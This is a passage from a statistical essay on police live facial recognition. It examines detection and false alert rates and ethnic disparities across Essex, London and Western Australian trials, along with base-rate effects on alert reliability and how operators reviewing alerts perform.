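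But the four may have been strangers. At NPL's rate, a crowd and a watchlist of that size would produce about eight false alerts at a threshold of 40, or two or three if the ethnic mix of the crowd matched the country's. Lookalikes alone could therefore have produced the four extra alerts, and an officer comparing a street image with a lookalike's photograph would also think they appeared to be the same person. The replay therefore only weakly supports the lower detection rate.

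### Why only one trial found an ethnic gap in detection

In Chelmsford, the software's recognition rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black people than for white people. Bland told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that an offender walking past cameras set up as they were in Essex was more likely to be identified if they were Black, and that this warranted further investigation. NPL found a 3.2-point gap in the same direction and reported that the variation between ethnic groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

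These results conflict less than they seem to. When a system catches nearly everyone, detection rates can't differ much between groups, so the same difference in odds produces a smaller gap near 90% than near 50%. NPL's rates of 90.8% for Black recruits and 87.6% for white ones mean that the odds of detection were 1.4 times as high for Black recruits. If Black actors in Chelmsford were recognised about 58% of the time and everyone else about 48%, which fits the overall rate, the odds were 1.5 times as high for Black actors.

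NPL's trial was also unlikely to detect a gap of the size it observed. The standard error on the difference between Black and white recruits was about 2.1 points, so a direct comparison would have found a true gap of 3.2 points significant only about a third of the time. At a threshold of 40, where recognition was more consistent from walk to walk, the variation in detection by ethnicity was statistically significant (p = 0.043). This is weak evidence on its own, because NPL ran many such tests and did not correct for their number.

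Whether the Cambridge result is statistically significant depends on how the researchers treated repeated walks by the same actor. If all 2,251 observations were independent, a 10-point gap between Black actors and everyone else would be about four standard errors, well past the conventional limit of roughly two. If each actor counted only once, it would be little more than one. NPL's data suggest a figure in between. If one person's walks were as similar as they were in NPL's trial, the gap would be about two standard errors.

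Together, the two trials make it likely that the software recognises Black men more often than white men. They do not support the same conclusion for women. In NPL's trial, the software recognised Black women on 87.8% of walks and white women on 88.8%.

### Four of six false alerts

Bland and Verrey also noted that four of the six false alerts in their test involved Black people, who accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations, or 23.8%. If each false alert was equally likely to fall on any observation, the chance that at least four of six would involve Black people is:

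P(4 or more) = Σ from *k* = 4 to 6 of C(6, *k*) × 0.238^*k* × 0.762^(6 − *k*) ≈ 3.2%

Here C(6, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* alerts from six. Rounding the share of Black participants up to a quarter gives 3.8%. Both figures are below the usual 5% threshold. The researchers wrote that chance alone was unlikely to explain the imbalance, though they called the finding suggestive.

The calculation assumes that the six alerts were independent, unlike NPL's seven, which came from only three people. Wilding and Booth say the Cambridge cases involved six people, which would meet the assumption. But if the six alerts came from only four people, two of them Black, the probability of an imbalance at least that large would be 24%. The result agrees with NPL's much stronger evidence of a disparity at lower thresholds, and that agreement is a better reason to believe it than the 3.2% probability.

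Six false alerts in 2,251 observations is also surprisingly high. With a watchlist of 2,000, we would expect about 0.04 false alerts at NPL's rate for threshold 55. The six probably occurred at lower thresholds, because Jennings writes that the Cambridge team thought the force could lower its threshold and still avoid any false alerts. A much longer watchlist could also explain them. Either way, they are weak evidence about false alerts at the setting the force uses.

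Essex Police said that neither study found that the algorithm disproportionately misidentifies people, but this went further than its evidence. NPL had too few false alerts at 55 to find a disparity, and Bland and Verrey thought they had probably seen one.

### Why the deployments stopped

The force last used the system before the pause on 26 August 2025. The public learned of the pause the following March, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* quotes a spokesperson who attributed it to the potential bias in the first study. In the impact assessment, Jennings gives a second reason, which is that the system had raised three false alerts in nine days:

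| Date in August 2025 | Reference image | What the force found |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.9 KB | The system should have rejected so poor an image |
| 23 | 9 KB, reasonable quality | Score of 55.19, just above the threshold; the two people looked alike |
| 26 | 216 KB, side view of a missing child | Score of 75.46; the two people looked very alike |

On its website, the force attributes all its false alerts to poor images, but this doesn't explain the last one well. The image file was more than twice the recommended size, and the problem was that it showed the child from the side. The wrong person scored 75, far above any false alert in NPL's test, which used custody-style pictures and produced none above 61. A rule against side views would have prevented that alert, but raising the threshold to 60 or 63 would not.

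### Fifty, fifty-one or fifty-five

The force had tested the system itself on police officers in July 2024 and concluded that a threshold of 45 was safe because there were no false alerts. It still set the threshold at 55, which was sensible because such a small group of officers was very unlikely to produce a false alert at either setting.

After the two studies, the Cambridge team suggested lowering the threshold. Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, doubted that lowering it to 51 was worthwhile. He also advised against going below 50 without an exceptional operational need, and against going above 55 because the system would miss more offenders who threaten the public.

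His floor of 50 looks too high for the watchlists that Essex uses. At 50, the software fails NPL's fairness criteria on a list of 18,000 people, but NPL classed it as equitable at both 50 and 45 on a list of 1,800. The lists on the force's website average about 2,230 people. At that length, the expected false-match rate for Black women is about 1 in 3,000 at a threshold of 50 and 1 in 1,600 at 45, both within NPL's limit of 1 in 1,000. The two studies therefore agree on this point more than the force's summaries suggest.

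Lowering the threshold still produces more false alerts. On a list of 2,230, NPL's overall rates imply one false alert per 46,000 faces at 55 and one per 15,000 at 50. With about 16,000 faces per deployment, that is about one false alert every three deployments at 55 and about one per deployment at 50.

The benefit of lowering the threshold to 51 depends on which trial better represents conditions in Essex. Taylor's figure of 1.7% more identifications at 51 comes from NPL's recordings, in which most faces scored well above the threshold. Each one-point increase in the threshold lowered the detection rate for NPL's recruits by about half a percentage point between 50 and 55, and by 1.2 percentage points between 60 and 63. If faces in Chelmsford generally scored lower, the detection rate there is more sensitive to the threshold, and lowering it to 51 could add five percentage points or more.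 If the cameras never captured the missing faces, lowering the threshold would add almost nothing.

The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public services in Essex, met in November and told the force not to ignore either study. It suggested bringing NPL and the Cambridge researchers together to work out why their results differed and testing the algorithm regularly in conditions suited to the county. The force says it relied on both reports and favoured neither. However, it kept the threshold at 55, which NPL's results supported but the Cambridge team had suggested lowering.

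### The restart

Essex Police issued a revised policy on 2 April 2026 and resumed deployments that month. According to Corsight, as reported by Biometric Update, the next 22 deployments scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, none of them false.

NPL's rate of 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800 implies six false alerts. For the average list of about 2,230, it implies nearly eight, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 2,200. Adjusting for the large share of Black women among NPL's recruits lowers the expected number to about 1.5. Seeing none is then unremarkable, with a probability of about 1 in 5.

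The deployments before the pause provide a larger check. Jennings gives 2,586,230 faces and four false alerts for 76 deployments. The face count fits the force's earlier figure of 1.7 million, so the 108,000 on its website is probably a mistake. At NPL's rate, that many faces would produce about 50 false alerts, or about 10 after adjusting for ethnicity. There were only four, perhaps partly because the system counts some people more than once as they walk past.

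Some false alerts may have been missed. Of the 173 alerts since the restart, 143 led to a stop and 30 did not. In the 16 deployments on its website, the force counts 26 alerts as correct although they led to no recorded stop. If a quarter of the 30 unresolved alerts were wrong, the total number of false alerts would match NPL's unadjusted prediction.

The system raised 4.6 correct alerts per deployment before the pause and 7.9 after the restart, an increase of about 70%. An improvement in the detection rate from 51% to 87% would produce that increase if nothing else had changed. But the force also chose new sites and dates and drew up new watchlists, and any of these could account for the rise.

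The system could have a clean record on false alerts at either detection rate. Its 173 alerts mean that it missed about 20 wanted people if it now catches 89% of those who walk past, or about 170 if it catches 51%. Adding 20 staff members' photographs to the watchlist and having those staff walk past during the next deployment would be enough to distinguish the two rates.

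## Base rates and the share of alerts that are correct

Even if Essex Police knew its detection rate, an officer could not judge from that alone how far to trust an alert. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the base rate, because every passer-by the police are not looking for is another chance for a false alert.

### From passers-by to alerts

Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on a watchlist of 18,000 images, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The police run Corsight's software at threshold 55. NPL estimates that at this setting it detects 89% of people on the watchlist and wrongly flags 1 in 5,700 of the others.

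On average, the system flags 8.9 of the ten wanted people and about 17.5 of the other 99,990, so 34% of the alerts are correct. If it detects 51% of wanted people, as in Chelmsford, it flags 5.1 of them and still flags about 17.5 other people, so 23% of the alerts are correct.

With a watchlist a tenth as long, the expected number of false alerts falls to 1.75. If the shorter list still includes all ten wanted people, 84% of alerts are correct at the higher detection rate and 74% at the lower one.

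Bayes' rule gives the same results as a formula. With *b* for the base rate and *d* for the detection rate:

share of alerts that are correct = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × FPIR)

Statisticians call the share of alerts that are correct the positive predictive value. It equals the chance that a passage is by a wanted person and sets off a correct alert, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance that a passage is by someone else and sets off a false alert.

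When wanted people are rare, 1 − *b* is almost 1, and the formula simplifies to:

correct alerts per false alert ≈ *b* × *d* / FPIR

Most alerts are therefore correct only if the base rate is higher than FPIR / *d*. In the example, the base rate must be higher than one wanted person per 5,100 passers-by at 89% detection, or one per 2,900 at 51%.

| Wanted people per 100,000 passers-by | List of 18,000, 89% detected | List of 18,000, 51% detected | List of 1,800, 89% detected | List of 1,800, 51% detected |
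|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 74% | 98% | 97% |
| 10 | 34% | 23% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 34% | 23% |

The detection rate has the smallest effect on these shares. Raising it from 51% to 89% less than doubles the number of correct alerts per false alert, while a tenfold change in the base rate or the false alert rate changes that number tenfold.

The argument is older than police use of facial recognition. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson applied it to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Attacks are so rare among harmless events that false alarms limit the software's value more than missed attacks do. Critics of polygraph screening make the same point about looking for spies among honest employees.

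### Why nearly every alert in a seeded trial is correct

NPL's recruits made 3,988 of the roughly 136,000 passages through the cameras in 2022, a base rate of about 1 in 34. If NPL had put their photographs on a watchlist of 18,000 and counted every alert, including those on the crowd, it would have expected about 3,560 correct alerts and 23 false ones, so over 99% would have been correct. In the example above, where the base rate is about 300 times lower, only 34% of alerts from the same software at the same threshold are correct.

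The share of alerts that are correct in such a trial is also a poor way to choose between products. With ten times the false alert rate, the share would still be 94% in the trial, a drop that a buyer might overlook, but it would be 5% in the example. Software that detected only 51% of the recruits would have a share of 99% in the trial, almost the same as software that detected 89%.

NPL did not publish a share of correct alerts that included volunteers, but a police force that places volunteers in a real deployment can easily produce one by adding their alerts to its totals. The force should count those alerts separately.

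### Errors per face and errors per alert

The Metropolitan Police held its first trials of LFR between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex studied six of them, in Soho, Romford and Stratford. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that eight of the system's 42 matches (19%) were correct. The force preferred to divide the wrong matches by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of 0.1%.

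The two figures are compatible. If the other 34 matches were 0.1% of all faces, the cameras scanned about 34,000 people, with one wrong match per 1,000 faces and one correct match per 4,250. The College of Policing now suggests a limit of about one false alert per 1,000 faces for most operations, so a force could roughly meet that limit and still be wrong about four out of five of the people its software flags.

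A similar dispute followed a trial in Western Australia in 2026. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that 100 deployments between June and October recorded 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and nine incorrect alerts. The force puts the incorrect alerts at 0.00065%, which is their share of all faces. They were about 3.1% of all alerts, as EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) points out.

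Bill Rowlings, chief executive of Civil Liberties Australia, accused the police of "severely gilding the lily", according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). He wanted to judge the system by how many of the 122 people arrested are convicted. If half were not, he said, the incorrect rate would be 50%.

Rowlings is right that 0.00065% doesn't show how reliable an alert is, but convictions would be a poor replacement. An alert is correct if it names the right person, whether or not a court later convicts them. If a man wanted for missing a court date later wins his case, the software still recognised him correctly. The conviction rate would also leave out most of the 146 registered sex offenders whom officers identified and spoke to. The 3.1% figure measures the reliability of alerts, which is the question Rowlings raised, and it is a good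 result for the police.

EconoTimes also notes that the force's summary does not give the number of arrests that followed directly from alerts. Most arrests probably did, since the 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and ten welfare checks add up to 278, close to the 283 correct alerts, although some people may appear in more than one category.

Someone deciding whether to walk past the van needs the rate per face, which is how often the system flags people like them. An officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert, which is the chance that the alert is wrong. In Western Australia, officers spoke to all nine people the system wrongly flagged. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that no one was arrested and no one complained.

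The rate per alert has a practical advantage, because police know how many alerts they received but may count faces inconsistently. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* gives 383,356 match attempts for the first 38 deployments in Essex, while the force later gave 1.7 million faces for the first 50 or so. That discrepancy doesn't affect the rate per alert for those 38 deployments, in which 60 of the 61 alerts were correct, or 98%.

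### One false alert in half a million faces

The British Transport Police trial on London's railways had a lower false alert rate per face than Western Australia's. It scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 deployments and produced only one alert, which was a false match, according to *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Российская газета based on The Guardian's.

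A share calculated from one alert means little. The absence of correct alerts among half a million faces is more useful evidence. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit is about one correct alert per 167,000 faces. Even if the system detected only 51% of wanted people, that limit implies that at most about one passer-by in 85,000 was on the watchlist.

Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, reports that fixed cameras in a Metropolitan Police pilot in Croydon, south London, scanned almost half a million people and raised one false alert, the same false alert rate as on the railway. But the Metropolitan Police credits the pilot with 173 arrests in 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026. If each arrest followed a correct alert, over 99% of the alerts were correct.

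| Deployments | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, six early trials | about 34,000 | 8 | 34 | 1 in 1,000 | 19% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 283 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 97% |
| Croydon, 2025–26 | almost 500,000 | at least 173 | 1 | about 1 in 500,000 | over 99% |
| London railways, 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | 1 | under 1 in 500,000 | 0% |

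Weak detection is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the last two rows. Croydon had at least one correct alert per 2,900 faces. If wanted people had been as common at the stations as in Croydon, the railway system's detection rate would have had to be less than 2% of the Croydon system's. A serious fault could cause that, but it seems more likely that few people on the watchlist used those stations while the cameras were there. Fraser Sampson, a specialist in biometrics and surveillance cameras, told The Guardian that the result depends on the site, the time of day, who is on the watchlist and how likely those people are to be present.

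Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) gives the first figures, published in June, which show one false alert among 330,000 faces. The next 170,000 or more faces produced no alerts. Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026) reports that the police have since extended the trial to November and to Underground stations. The 18 deployments averaged about 28,000 faces each. At the upper limit above, police would get one correct alert every six deployments, so more deployments would be of little use unless a new watchlist or the new stations raise the base rate.

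### Estimating the base rate from the alerts

Police can estimate how common wanted people are in a crowd by running the calculation backwards:

base rate = correct alerts / (faces scanned × detection rate)

Cambridgeshire Police first used LFR in Peterborough in May 2026. *Facial recognition sting scans 34,000 faces in six hours* (Elworthy, 2026) gives the size of the crowd, and *Facial Recognition Cameras Return to Peterborough City Centre* (Dublin, 2026) quotes an inspector who counted seven positive identifications. If the system detected 89% of the wanted people who passed it, there were about eight, or 1 in 4,300 faces scanned. If it detected 51%, there were nearly 14, or 1 in 2,500.

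With only seven correct alerts, chance adds more uncertainty than the unknown detection rate does. If similar deployments averaged seven, a single day could easily produce three or twelve. Allowing for both widens the range to between about 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 11,000. More deployments would narrow it. The force had scanned 56,000 faces in the city by September, according to *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (Elworthy, 2026). At the first day's rate, those scans would have produced about 12 correct alerts.

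The force can predict the share of alerts that will be correct without knowing the detection rate. That share depends on *b* × *d*, the number of correct alerts per face, which the force can observe directly. If its false alert rate were 1 in 5,700, it would expect about six false alerts alongside those seven correct ones, whether the software had caught half the wanted people or nearly all of them. It would need the detection rate to estimate the number of misses, which is about one at 89% and nearly seven at 51%.

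The calculation also assumes that the number of faces scanned equals the number of passages. If the software counts some people twice, wanted people are more common than estimated.

A base rate from one day may not hold for the next, even on the same streets. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists the following results for Manchester city centre:

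| Date | Images on watchlist | Faces seen | Alerts, all counted as true | Faces per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | 9,233 | 40,766 | 15 | 2,700 |
| 19 December 2025 | 9,290 | 21,818 | 14 | 1,600 |
| 29 December 2025 | 8,684 | 34,400 | 11 | 3,100 |
| 5 January 2026 | 9,340 | 7,397 | 8 | 900 |
| 9 January 2026 | 9,361 | 10,103 | 7 | 1,400 |

The number of faces varied more than fivefold, but the number of alerts only doubled. If every face were equally likely to set off a correct alert, differences this large would occur only about 3% of the time. Christmas shoppers probably enlarged the crowd while the number of wanted people stayed fairly steady. If so, a higher share of alerts should be correct on quiet days, because only false alerts grow in proportion to the crowd.

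The Manchester cameras raised no known false alerts over the five days. Greater Manchester Police counts confirmed and unconfirmed true alerts separately, and officers did not confirm three of the 55. Even if all three were wrong, 95% of the alerts would have been correct.

The Perth Royal Show had a lower base rate than the rest of the trial in Western Australia. Police scanned 223,749 faces there and received 15 alerts, or one per 14,900 faces, compared with one per 4,200 everywhere else. If the nine false alerts in the whole trial were spread evenly over the faces scanned, one or two would have occurred at the show, and about 10% of the alerts there would have been wrong, compared with 3% elsewhere, even though the same force used the same technology throughout.

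### Keeping false alerts few

Supporters of LFR can reply that the base-rate objection, though mathematically correct, assumes too many false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's record supports this reply. The share of its matches that were correct rose from 19% in the early trials to the 99.5% that POST reports for 2024–25. Correct alerts per face rose about threefold, while false alerts fell from about 1 in 1,000 faces to about 1 in 300,000, so nearly all of the improvement came from the lower false alert rate.

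The force had ten false alerts, far fewer than the official tests would suggest. NPL's false alert rate for the NEC software was 1 in 6,000 at a threshold of 0.6, which Biometric Update describes as the default. At that rate, three million faces would produce 500 false alerts. With the same number of correct alerts, about 80% of alerts would have been correct. The force may have used a stricter threshold, and NPL deliberately recruited many people from the groups with the most false alerts.

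The share of alerts that are correct can also differ between groups. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of those ten false alerts involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force said that the sample was very small and that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant. The second claim is doubtful unless the deployments were in areas with a very large Black population. If false alerts were equally likely for passers-by of every ethnicity, the chance of eight or more out of ten involving Black people would be about 1% where 40% of passers-by were Black, and would exceed 5% only where about half or more were. Even so, if a third of the correct alerts involved Black people, about 99% of the alerts on Black people were correct.

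#### A stricter threshold

The Corsight results show what a force gives up when it raises the threshold. For the example of ten wanted people among 100,000 passers-by and a list of 18,000 images:

| Threshold | Wanted people found | False alerts | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 9.4 | 120 | 7% |
| 50 | 9.2 | 53 | 15% |
| 55 | 8.9 | 17.5 | 34% |
| 60 | 8.7 | 5 | 63% |

With a threshold of 60 instead of 55, the system misses one more wanted person in about 40 and raises 12 or 13 fewer false alerts for every 100,000 passers-by. A force that lowers its threshold from 60 to 55 gets nearly 50 extra false alerts for each extra wanted person it finds. Lowering it from 55 to 50 adds about 150 for each extra person found. Few police chiefs would accept 150 extra false alerts to find one more shoplifter, though some might to find a murder suspect.

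These trade-offs are uncertain, because the false alert rate at threshold 60 is based on two alerts for one woman, and a stricter threshold would miss more wanted people at a site with poorer images. The Western Australian police describe their threshold as "conservative", but without the detection rate nobody can tell how many wanted people it caused the system to miss.

#### A shorter list

The benefit of a shorter watchlist depends on who comes off it. In the first example, cutting the list to a tenth raised the share of correct alerts from 34% to 84% because all ten wanted passers-by stayed on it. If the force had cut the list at random, on average only one of the ten would have remained. The share would still be 34%, with 0.89 correct alerts for every 1.75 false ones.

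Each image added to the watchlist produces about the same small number of false alerts, roughly 0.001 per 100,000 passers-by at threshold 55. The number of correct alerts it produces depends on how likely the person shown is to walk past the camera. At 89% detection, an image produces more correct alerts than false ones if the person has at least a 1 in 900 chance of being among those 100,000 passers-by. Someone who lives nearby and is wanted by the local court probably meets that test, while someone last seen 300 miles away probably does not.

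Greater Manchester Police appears to vary its watchlists by site. The day after using 9,233 images in the city centre, it used 2,734 at Pendleton Precinct, where the cameras scanned 1,824 faces and raised no alerts. Essex has generally used about 2,000 images, and Western Australia's watchlist held around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update.

Shortening the watchlist can let wanted people pass undetected without lowering the detection rate. If a force removes a wanted man because he is unlikely to be in town and he walks past the van anyway, he is not counted as a miss.

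## The officer who checks the alert

Police use the software together with an operator who checks its alerts, but NPL's trials measured only the software. The operator can dismiss a correct alert, which lets a wanted person walk on, or accept a false one, which sends officers to the wrong person.

### Lookalikes that pass a strict threshold

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, a study sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security. They gave 801 volunteers no training and asked each to judge 12 pairs of passport-style photographs. Nine pairs showed different people whom one of four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, and three showed the same person on different days. The volunteers answered on a seven-point scale, and "I am not sure" counted as a rejection. They did not know what the algorithm had decided.

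| Algorithm's false match rate per comparison | False matches that volunteers accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 21% |

At the strictest setting, the volunteers still caught about 79% of the false matches. The paper also states that detection fell by more than half, but its figures show instead that the share of false matches the volunteers accepted more than doubled.

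The likely reason is that a higher threshold removes the false matches between people who are only vaguely similar. The remaining pairs are the ones the software scores as most alike, and people tend to find them alike too. A better algorithm should have the same effect, because it no longer makes the mistakes that anyone could spot. Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier work that found this, but their own study did not test it, since the four products they used were about equally accurate. Essex Police's last false alert before its pause fits the pattern. It scored 75, and the force noted that the two people looked very alike.

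Stricter settings are still safer overall. Tightening the setting from 1 false match in 1,000 comparisons to 1 in 100,000 cuts false matches a hundredfold. Volunteers accept about two and a half times as large a share of those that remain, so the number of false matches they accept falls about fortyfold.

Police settings are stricter than any in the study. NPL's results for Corsight's software at threshold 55 imply about one false match in 100 million comparisons. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do worse at such settings, but their collection of about 2,100 faces was too small to contain lookalikes close enough to be falsely matched at them. The study's photographs were also much clearer than street images.

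The choice of algorithm also affected how often volunteers accepted false matches. At the strictest setting, they accepted about 29% of one product's false matches and about 17% of those from two others. A force choosing between equally accurate products could reasonably prefer the one whose false matches its operators reject more often.

The volunteers also rejected a third of the correct matches. The researchers had picked the lowest-scoring correct pairs, so this probably overstates the loss for ordinary alerts, but it shows that checking can discard correct matches. In the earlier example of ten wanted people among 100,000 passers-by, a threshold of 55 gives 8.9 correct and 17.5 false alerts. If operators performed like these volunteers, officers would stop about 6.0 wanted people and 3.7 others, so 62% of stops would be correct. Raising the threshold to 60 and skipping the check would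 give almost the same share, 63%, and find 8.7 wanted people. Operators would have to be much better than the volunteers for the check to work better than raising the threshold by five points.

### When false matches are rare

People searching for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage, miss it more often than people searching for something common. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

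Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. They separated sensitivity (how well people can tell a target from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence people require before reporting one). Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it made people require much more evidence. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in the criterion, which may indicate publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

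An operator checking alerts rarely sees a false match, so after a hundred correct alerts in a row they should be more inclined to accept the next one. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* (Growns, Dunn and colleagues, 2022) describes this error among people comparing fingerprints, who more often call prints from different people a match when most pairs do match. For faces, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people missed about 25% of mismatched pairs when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were.

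Experience doesn't seem to stop people from missing fake documents when fakes are rare. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) ran three experiments in which people compared a face with an identity document. The second had about 700 participants, including 135 police officers, border staff and other security workers. Like untrained people, the security workers were more likely to accept a fake document when fakes were rare.

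The evidence is mixed. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found no significant loss of accuracy when mismatches fell from 50% of pairs to 10% and 5%, although people leaned more towards answering "match". But each condition had only 40 pairs, so the 5% condition contained just two mismatches, too few to measure a miss rate well.

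Another difference is that Kokje and colleagues did not tell participants whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people got feedback after every decision. Police operators get feedback on the alerts they accept, because officers check the person's identity, but none on the alerts they dismiss.

The arithmetic of signal detection shows how large the effect could be. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is:

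*d′* = *z*(share of correct matches accepted) − *z*(share of false matches accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% is 0 and 95% is about 1.64. In the Department of Homeland Security study, *d′* was 1.24 at the strictest setting. If an operator had the same sensitivity but had become so used to correct alerts that they rejected only 5% of them, *z* for false matches would be 1.64 − 1.24 = 0.40. The operator would then accept about 66% of the false matches instead of 21%.

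This may even be sensible. Ten of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false. Operators who behaved like the volunteers would have dismissed about 680 correct alerts to catch eight false ones. The more trusting operator would have dismissed about 100 to catch three or four. In the force's early trials, where 34 of 42 alerts were wrong, a sceptical operator would have been far more useful. Human review therefore adds the least protection per alert where the software makes the fewest mistakes.

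### Following the software

An operator also knows that the software has already flagged a match. In the first experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 94 people judged 192 pairs of faces, mostly with advice from a real algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. They did 19.3% better when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. Deference probably doesn't explain all of that gap, because the algorithm's mistakes fell on 14 pairs, and pairs that software gets wrong tend to be hard for people too.

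People don't always follow an algorithm's advice. Carragher and Hancock (2022) found that people helped by an accurate algorithm did worse than the algorithm alone, because they missed its errors and overruled many of its correct decisions. Mueller and colleagues gave participants the output of a system that made no mistakes on the test and told them it was over 99.9% accurate, yet no participant got every pair right.

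Mueller and colleagues also compared showing people a bare "match" or "mismatch" with showing them a similarity score. People who saw only the label became more biased towards "match" and were overconfident about pairs close to the threshold. Mueller and colleagues recommend showing scores. I would want a test on real errors first, because the system in their study made none. Kokje and colleagues included wrong advice in their study, and the scores did not help. In Essex, an operator who saw the scores would have known that one false alert from August 2025, at 55.19, was marginal, but would have been reassured about another false alert, at 75.46.

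Operators must decide before the person is out of reach, and in ten seconds a pedestrian covers about 12 metres. Hua (2023) gave 56 people two, five or ten seconds to judge each pair. They answered once on their own, saw the algorithm's decision and then answered again, so Hua could count how often they changed their minds. Time pressure had no significant overall effect, but accuracy on mismatched pairs was lower, and people often followed the algorithm when it was wrong. A later article by Hua, Hancock and Carragher, which Edakoth and colleagues cite, reports that time pressure does increase reliance on the algorithm.

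There is little evidence from street use. In Western Australia, officers spoke to all nine people whom the system wrongly flagged, which suggests that the operators caught none of the false alerts. If operators had a 79% chance of catching each false alert, they would almost never miss nine in a row. But the force may have counted an alert as incorrect only after officers had followed it up, in which case the nine would exclude any false alerts that operators dismissed.

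### What a staged test can measure

Experiments in which recruits judge pairs of photographs can show how well people tell lookalikes apart and which algorithm's mistakes are hardest to spot, but not what share of false alerts an operator will accept on a given street, because that depends on the mix of true and false alerts. Three-quarters of the pairs in the Department of Homeland Security study were false matches, which gave volunteers good reason to be suspicious. They accepted 21% of the false matches and rejected a third of the correct ones. For London, the first figure is probably too low and the second too high.

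In a seeded trial, by contrast, volunteers walk past the cameras and nearly all the alerts are correct, so an operator who accepted every alert would score almost perfectly.

The stakes in these experiments also differ from those in public use. Participants in the experiments by Mueller and colleagues earned £4.50 whatever they decided, and nobody was stopped because of them. Mueller and colleagues suggest that officials who know the cost of an error may be less biased, and want a study of police and border staff. The experiments by Weatherford and colleagues included security workers but don't settle this, because the workers were answering an online survey. None of these tests included what happens next on the street, where an officer can see the person's height, ask their name and look at a bank card. Some false alerts that get past the operator will end there, though the person will still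 have had an unwelcome conversation.

### Planting false matches in live work

Airports can test baggage screeners on the job with *threat image projection* software, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted images. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

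A police force could do the same with false matches. Staff members could agree to walk past the camera during a deployment, and the force could search its custody images for a close lookalike of each one. It would put the lookalike's photograph on the watchlist so that the staff member sets off an alert known to be false. The system would reveal the test after the operator decided and before officers moved.

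The Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts in a year, too few to measure how often its operators accept a false match. If they accepted 20% of false matches, an estimate from ten alerts would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Planting one false alert for every ten alerts the system generates would add about 208 a year and cut the standard error to about three points.

Planted alerts are hard to make realistic. When 51 airport screeners rated 600 projected images, they judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws will score well without being good at finding guns. Live images of staff would avoid this problem because they have the same light and background as other alerts, but good lookalikes are scarce. Only three of NPL's 401 recruits matched a stranger among 180,000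 images at threshold 55, so a force would need many volunteers or a much larger image collection to search.

Planted tests may also improve performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared among Ls on 10% of screens. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 screens with feedback, either spread through the task with a T on every one or shown in a single block with a T on half. Later experiments suggested that the added screens worked by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly helped with targets that resembled the planted ones. Planted lookalikes might therefore do little to help an operator notice a false match caused by a blurred thumbnail, a problem Essex has also had.

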